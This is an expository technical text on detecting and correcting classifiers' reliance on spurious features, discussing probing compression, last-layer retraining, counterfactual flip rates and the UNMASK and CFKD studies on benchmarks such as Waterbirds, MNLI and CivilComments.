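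The usual reply is that the benchmarks use real data, so if accuracy under shift rises with accuracy on the original distribution, harmful spurious correlations must be rare in practice. This argument has some merit, since a hospital that expects only the kinds of shift found in such a benchmark has little reason to give up accuracy to guard against a spurious correlation reversing.

However, average accuracy can rise while accuracy on some examples falls. In the target with 85% agreement, accuracy on the 15% of photographs with an unusual background drops from 80% to 0% as the models get better on the source. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used benchmarks for such examples and found coherent subsets, sometimes over half of the shifted test set, on which models with higher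 source accuracy tended to have lower target accuracy. Such a search can find some examples by chance, so anyone repeating it should confirm the result on models that the search didn't use.

These findings weaken the claim that harmful correlations are rare, but they don't show how often a deployed model would encounter enough examples of them to lose accuracy overall. If unweighted models that do better on the source also do better on the target, a good target score is weak evidence that reweighting protects against a changed correlation. In that case, the tester should separately check the examples where the spurious feature predicts the wrong label.

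## Finding out which features the model relies on

Accuracy on several shifts shows where a model fails, but there is usually more than one possible explanation for the failures. If a model trained on reweighted samples classifies cows on sand more accurately, it may have started to use the animal's shape, or it may still use the background in a less harmful way. Attempts to settle this by examining the network often conflate three questions: whether the network encodes a feature, whether its final layer gives that feature much weight, and whether its output depends on that feature.

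The cow and camel example shows how the answers can differ. Suppose a network computes the shape and the background as two numbers, each +1 if it points to "cow" and −1 if it points to "camel". The final layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get the log-odds of "cow". The best weights follow from the log-odds worked out earlier:

| Training data weighted to | Weight on shape | Weight on background | Background readable from the network | Predictions that change with the background | Predictions that change with the shape |
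|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% agreement (unweighted) | 1.39 | 2.94 | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| 50% agreement | 1.39 | 0 | Yes | 0% | 100% |
| 30% agreement | 1.39 | −0.85 | Yes | 0% | 100% |
| 5% agreement | 1.39 | −2.94 | Yes | 100% | 0% |

All four networks encode the background equally well, but only two change their predictions when it changes. With 30% agreement, the background affects the probabilities but not which class is more likely. An animal shaped like a cow is a cow with 63% probability on grass and 90% on sand.

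Final-layer weights are harder to interpret in a real network, because each unit usually responds to a mixture of features. Suppose one unit computes shape plus background and another computes background alone. A final layer with weights of 1 and −1 subtracts the second from the first, which leaves only the shape. The background unit has a large weight, yet the output doesn't depend on the background.

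### What a probe can find

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from a network's internal representation. The network stays fixed while the probe trains. If a probe can predict from the representation alone whether a bird was on water, the network encodes the background.

Probe accuracy can be misleading, because a probe with enough training data may memorise examples or piece together a property that the network barely represents. The compression score also takes into account how easily the probe learns. Imagine sending someone the property's value for $n$ examples when they already have the representations. With $K$ equally likely values and no probe, this takes $n\log_2 K$ bits. With a probe, the sender divides the examples into blocks, sends the first block without help, trains the probe on it, and uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next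 block. The probe then trains on both blocks, and so on. A value to which the probe gave probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. If the total is $L_{\text{online}}$, the compression is

$$C = \frac{n\log_2 K}{L_{\text{online}}}$$

For 1,000 examples of a balanced yes-or-no property, a compression of 3.2 means the values take about 312 bits instead of 1,000. A probe that predicts well after only a few examples gets a high compression.

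In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) used this score to check whether methods that make predictions less biased also remove the bias from the network. They fine-tuned BERT on two natural language inference datasets, SNLI and MNLI (also called MultiNLI). The task is to decide whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. They also used FEVER, a fact-checking dataset.

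The spurious features were negation words, which often accompany contradictions, and word overlap, which often accompanies entailment. HANS, a test set built to expose reliance on overlap, contains pairs where every word of the hypothesis is in the premise. For example, "the judge thanked the lawyer" doesn't entail "the lawyer thanked the judge", but a model that relies on overlap will label the pair as entailment.

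All the debiasing methods used a bias-only model. One of them, debiased focal loss, reweights the training examples by multiplying each example's loss by $(1-p_b)^\gamma$, where $p_b$ is the probability that the bias-only model gives the correct label. With $\gamma = 2$, an example has a weight of 0.01 if $p_b$ is 0.9 and 0.64 if $p_b$ is 0.2. Another method, product of experts, adds the bias-only model's log-probabilities to the main model's during training, so that learning what the bias-only model already predicts reduces the main model's loss less.

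The table shows part of the MNLI results, averaged over five seeds. In the subsequence case, the hypothesis is a continuous stretch of the premise. The HANS figures are accuracies on pairs where overlap is misleading:

| Network | Compression, overlap | HANS, overlap | Compression, subsequence | HANS, subsequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | – | 1.4 | – |
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
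| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9% | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| Product of experts | 3.6 | 63.5% | 3.9 | 13.2% |
| Debiased focal loss | 4.9 | 74.0% | 4.7 | 57.6% |

The last two rows use a very small network as the bias-only model. All eight debiased networks were more accurate than the ordinary one on these HANS pairs, and overlap was also easier to read from them. Increasing $\gamma$ from 1 to 4, which makes the weights more uneven, raised the compression further. Compression for nine other linguistic properties, such as tense and sentence length, was on average close to that of the ordinary network, so the debiased networks were not encoding more of everything.

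The pattern wasn't universal. On SNLI, two methods improved accuracy on HANS without raising compression. On FEVER, the best method raised compression only from 2.97 to 3.31, and some methods' increases were no larger than the variation between seeds. Mendelson and Belinkov also correlated each method's gain in compression with its gain in accuracy on a shifted test. Six of the seven correlations were positive, from 0.29 to 0.76, and the one for negation on MNLI was −0.26. Each is based on only six to eight models, so none would be significant at the 5% level by itself. There is therefore stronger evidence that debiasing often makes the bias easier to read than that more successful debiasing makes it easier still.

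The probing results don't show that the debiased networks' predictions relied more on overlap, because the probe learns its own weights, which may be unrelated to those in the network's final layer. The HANS results suggest that reliance on overlap fell as compression rose. A network might even need a clear representation of overlap to cancel its effect, as in the two-unit example, although the study didn't test this.

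The results are evidence against the claim that reweighting stopped a network from encoding the spurious feature. If the feature is still encoded, later fine-tuning on data with the old correlation could easily make the network rely on it again. A failed linear probe is weak evidence that a feature is absent, because the network may encode the feature nonlinearly.

### Retraining only the last layer

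If a network encodes both the bird and the background, changing how the final layer weights them may be enough to make it robust. Kirichenko and colleagues, who introduced this method, first checked whether networks trained without reweighting had learned to recognise the birds in Waterbirds by replacing the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. This raised worst-group accuracy from 73.8% to 93.7% for the network trained with the usual 95% correlation between bird and background, and from 38.4% to 94% for one trained without any birds on unusual backgrounds. Training on grey backgrounds from the start gave 95.5%, so the spurious correlation had done little damage to the networks' ability to recognise birds.

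Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), works as follows:

1. Train a network on all the training data without weights.
2. Discard its final layer and freeze the rest.
3. Take held-out data with group labels, keep every example from the smallest group, and draw the same number at random from each of the others.
4. Run these examples through the frozen network and record the features that would have gone into the final layer.
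5. Fit a logistic regression from the features to the labels, with an L1 penalty, which sets the weights of many features to exactly zero.
6. Repeat the last three steps with ten random balanced subsets and average the resulting weights.

The only setting to tune is the strength of the penalty. For this, they fit the regression on one half of the held-out data, test it on the other half, and then refit it on all of it. The results on the two image benchmarks were:

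| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted training | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| Last layer retrained | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |

Retraining one layer therefore did about as well as group DRO, which adjusts the whole network. On MultiNLI, retraining one layer raised worst-group accuracy from 65.9% to 74.7%, three points below group DRO.

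A fairer way to compare the features is to retrain the last layer of both networks on the same balanced data. If group DRO produces better features, its network should still perform better afterwards. Izmailov and colleagues (2022) evaluated features this way and, according to Kirichenko and colleagues, found that on several problems the features from unweighted training were highly competitive with those from group DRO. This suggests that group DRO's gains come largely from better use of features that unweighted training also learns.

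Higher worst-group accuracy is therefore weak evidence that reweighting made a network learn better features. The reweighted network can still be more robust, since a network that gives the bird the right weight will handle the same changes in background however it learned to recognise birds. But someone who claims better features should show that the advantage remains after retraining the last layers of both the reweighted and unweighted networks. If it doesn't, retraining only the unweighted network's last layer would have given the same result with less computation.

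Networks trained without reweighting don't always learn the core features well enough for a new last layer to recover them. The Waterbirds and CelebA networks were pretrained on ImageNet and may have learned much about birds and faces there. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half, as the spurious feature, and a harder picture in the bottom half, as the core feature. When the digit agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a new last layer could recover the core feature almost as well as a network trained on that feature alone. When the digit always agreed, a new last layer still worked well if the bottom half was another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it was a photograph of a car or truck.

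Ordinary photographs show a similar limit. On images whose shape and texture point to different classes, a standard ImageNet network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining only its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%. Changes to earlier layers can matter a great deal, so the finding about group DRO doesn't necessarily apply to every kind of training.

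### Counterfactual edits and flip rates

The most direct way to find out whether the output depends on a feature is to change only that feature and run the model again. Pasting the animal onto another background tests reliance on the background, while replacing the cow with a camel on the same background tests reliance on the core feature. The flip rate is the share of inputs whose predicted label changes.

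The following counts are invented. A tester takes 200 photographs, with equal numbers from each of the four groups, and makes three edited versions of each:

| Edit | Unweighted model, flips | Weighted model, flips |
|---|---|---|
| Other type of background | 112 (56%) | 38 (19%) |
| Different background of the same type | 10 (5%) | 8 (4%) |
| Other animal, same background | 84 (42%) | 156 (78%) |

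Putting the animal on a different patch of grass keeps the spurious feature the same, so any flips come from the cutting and pasting or from irrelevant details. Subtracting this flip rate gives a rough estimate of the background's own effect, which is 51 percentage points for the unweighted model and 15 for the weighted one. The weighted model also responds much more to the animal, which matters because a model that always predicts "cow" would have a flip rate of zero for every edit.

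The direction of the flips shows whether the weights went too far. If 31 of the weighted model's 38 flips were towards the animal usually found on the new background and 7 were away from it, the model would still rely slightly on the original correlation. If 7 were towards that animal and 31 were away from it, the weights would have reversed the correlation. The total flip rate is the same in both cases, just as it is 100% for both the first and last networks in the opening table.

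Flip rates miss changes that don't cross the decision boundary, such as the change from 63% to 90% with 30% agreement. The average change in probability includes these, but it shrinks if the model becomes less confident about everything. Reporting both is safer, for edits to the core feature as well as the spurious one.

### Testing text classifiers with generated edits

Text is harder to edit than an image with a pasted-on background, because removing a word can change the meaning. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses language models to automate the search for surface patterns in text. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each with a line of code that checks whether a text contains it. For MNLI, this produced 625 candidates. Removing duplicates and faulty code left 172, and statistical tests on two separate parts of the data narrowed these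 to ten that were strongly linked to a label.

GPT-4o then rewrites examples to remove a pattern while keeping the correct label. The code checks that the pattern has gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the label. For each edited pair, the system measures the change in the probability of the label associated with the pattern:

$$\Delta p = p(y_k \mid \text{edited text}) - p(y_k \mid \text{original text})$$

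It concludes that the classifier relies on the pattern if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average, with a p-value below 0.01.

BERT passed this test for nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa, a similar network with more thorough pretraining, for six. Removing word overlap lowered the probability of entailment by up to 15 points, and removing negation from the hypothesis lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.9 points. Three patterns linked to contradiction affected BERT but hardly affected RoBERTa, although both networks had trained on the same data.

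One pattern failed the test for both networks: a word such as "always" or "every" in the premise together with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. It had the strongest association of the ten patterns, with an odds ratio of 10.01 for contradiction. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. That is true, but this pattern is poor evidence for it. The average shift was −7.4 points, larger than for two patterns that passed. The pattern was so rare that only 27 edited pairs were available, so the test had a power of 0.34, meaning it would detect an effect of this size only about a third of the time. With the same average shift and spread, about 70 pairs would have been enough to pass.

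Tests on film reviews support the principle better. Words such as "excellent" and "terrible" were strongly associated with the labels, but none of the 13 patterns tested had a significant effect on BERT, and the average shifts were below one point. Because the edits had to preserve the review's opinion, the result shows that BERT could classify the opinion without those particular words, but not that it doesn't use them when they are present.

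### Faults in the edits

A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits from the UNMASK study and found that 94 kept the correct label. Five of the six failures were among the 50 edits for natural language inference, and usually occurred because the new wording softened a contradiction, for example by changing "never" to "rarely". Even a perfect classifier's prediction would change after such an edit. If one edit in ten turned a contradiction into a neutral pair and lowered the probability of contradiction by 80 points, the average shift would be 8 points, about the size of several effects in the study. The real contribution of these label errors is probably smaller, because the failures were borderline cases. Label errors are also a poor explanation for the three patterns that affected only BERT, since RoBERTa's predictions hardly changed on the same edits.

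Many texts contain several patterns, and by default GPT-4o removed them together. For those texts, the measured shift is an upper bound on the effect of any single pattern. On CivilComments, all ten patterns passed the significance test when GPT-4o removed them together, but interjections no longer had a significant effect on BERT when it removed one pattern at a time.

An edit can also remove too little. In one example, the hypothesis was that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form, and the edited version was that they "cannot" use it. The code counted the negation as gone because its word list included "can't" but not "cannot". This kind of error makes a classifier look less reliant on negation than it is.

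The test also doesn't establish that a pattern is spurious. On CivilComments, the largest shift, about −67 points, came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Insults often make a comment toxic, so many people would call them a core feature. Whether they are core or spurious depends on the distributions the model has to handle, as with the metal token in the X-rays.

Ravuru and Srivastava also used the patterns as group labels for retraining BERT's last layer. On CivilComments, this raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, slightly above the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues got with human group labels. On MNLI, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 62.1% to 37.9% and didn't improve accuracy on HANS. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that a new last layer can't correct for patterns spread across three labels. But last-layer retraining had worked on MNLI with held-out examples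 and groups based only on negation words, so the failure may be due to the larger set of patterns or the reuse of training data.

Retraining BERT's last layer reduced the average shift by 62% across the patterns the model relied on. A model can therefore respond less to these edits while becoming less accurate on its worst group. Erasing the patterns from the representation was no better on MNLI, where it lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy by about 15 points.

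### Letting the model's own errors suggest the edit

The edits so far start from a feature that someone suspects. Another approach is to search for a small, realistic change that flips the prediction, then have a person look at what changed. Suppose a model has to recognise smiles in photographs where a watermark tends to be bolder on smiling faces. If the search changes "not smiling" to "smiling" by turning up the corners of the mouth, the model is using the core feature. If the search only makes the watermark bolder, the model is using the watermark. The search has to stay close to realistic images, because otherwise it may find faint noise that flips the prediction without revealing a recognisable feature.

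Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) uses such edits to correct the model. A teacher, either a human expert or a reliable model, labels each edited image. If the teacher still labels the face as not smiling, the edit changed only a spurious feature, and the image joins the training set with its original label. The model then trains again, and the process can repeat. These images fill in the rare groups, so the method can work even when a group has no training examples. The share of edits that change the teacher's label also measures how much the model relies on the core feature.

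*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared CFKD with group DRO, last-layer retraining and two methods that suppress the direction of a spurious feature inside the network. The study used five image datasets, including tissue samples from two hospitals whose images had different colour casts. To imitate medical applications with little data, four of the datasets were limited to 800 training and 200 validation images, and the smallest groups each had only 8 training and 2 validation images. Methods based on explanations of the model's decisions generally did better than group DRO and last-layer retraining, and CFKD was the most consistently effective.

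The setting is realistic for some users, but it disadvantages methods that depend on existing minority examples. Last-layer retraining has at most a few dozen balanced images, and group DRO was used to correct an already biased network instead of training one from the start. CFKD can create new minority examples and has a teacher to label them, so it also gets information that the other methods lack. Bender is one of CFKD's developers, which is another reason to want a replication by others. The ranking doesn't contradict the good results for group DRO on datasets with hundreds of minority examples.

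The study's findings about group labels apply more widely. Most of the methods need group labels, which are often impractical to add by hand. The automatic alternative that Delzer and Bender tested struggled with complex features and severe imbalance. They also found that choosing between models was unreliable with so few minority examples for validation. Accuracy on a group of two images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

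### Heatmaps and features that nobody tested

That automatic alternative, spectral relevance analysis, starts from saliency maps, which colour each part of an image according to its contribution to the prediction. It groups similar maps, and a person then examines the groups. If the model recognises some horses by their shape and others by a copyright tag in the corner, the two kinds of map should fall into separate groups.

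A single map that highlights the bird doesn't prove that the model ignores the background, though people often treat it as proof. Delzer and Bender point out that a map can look fine simply because that image doesn't contain the spurious feature. Maps are also hard to read when features overlap. For example, a colour cast covers the whole tissue sample, so a bright region could reflect either the colour or the cells. And a region's score doesn't show what the model would have predicted if that region had been different. If a map highlights a watermark, a good next step is to edit the watermark and measure the flip rate.

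Removing a feature from an image causes a similar problem, because the blank region is still an input. Kirichenko and colleagues note that when they blacked out the digit in the top half of an image, the network could have treated the empty space as a 1, because a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0. Accuracy after such an edit may understate how well the network has learned the core feature. Replacing a 0 with a 1, or a 1 with a 0, avoids this problem.

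The hardest features to test are those nobody suspects. Automated searches help, but they find only the kinds of features they can represent. UNMASK can find word lists and sentence lengths, but not topic or writing style. Even among the eight identities that CivilComments labels, it found patterns for six and missed "male" and "female". A search for edits that flip the prediction can find features no one has named, but only if the image generator can change them and the person reviewing the results notices.

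Editing the known features also gives an estimate of how much of the accuracy drop they leave unexplained. Suppose a model scores 90% on the source and 70% on the target, and putting the target animals back on their usual backgrounds raises its accuracy to 75%. The other 15 points of the drop must have another cause, which could be a second spurious feature, harder images or damage from the edits. Comparing the remaining errors with correctly classified images from the same group is a reasonable way to look for the next feature to edit.
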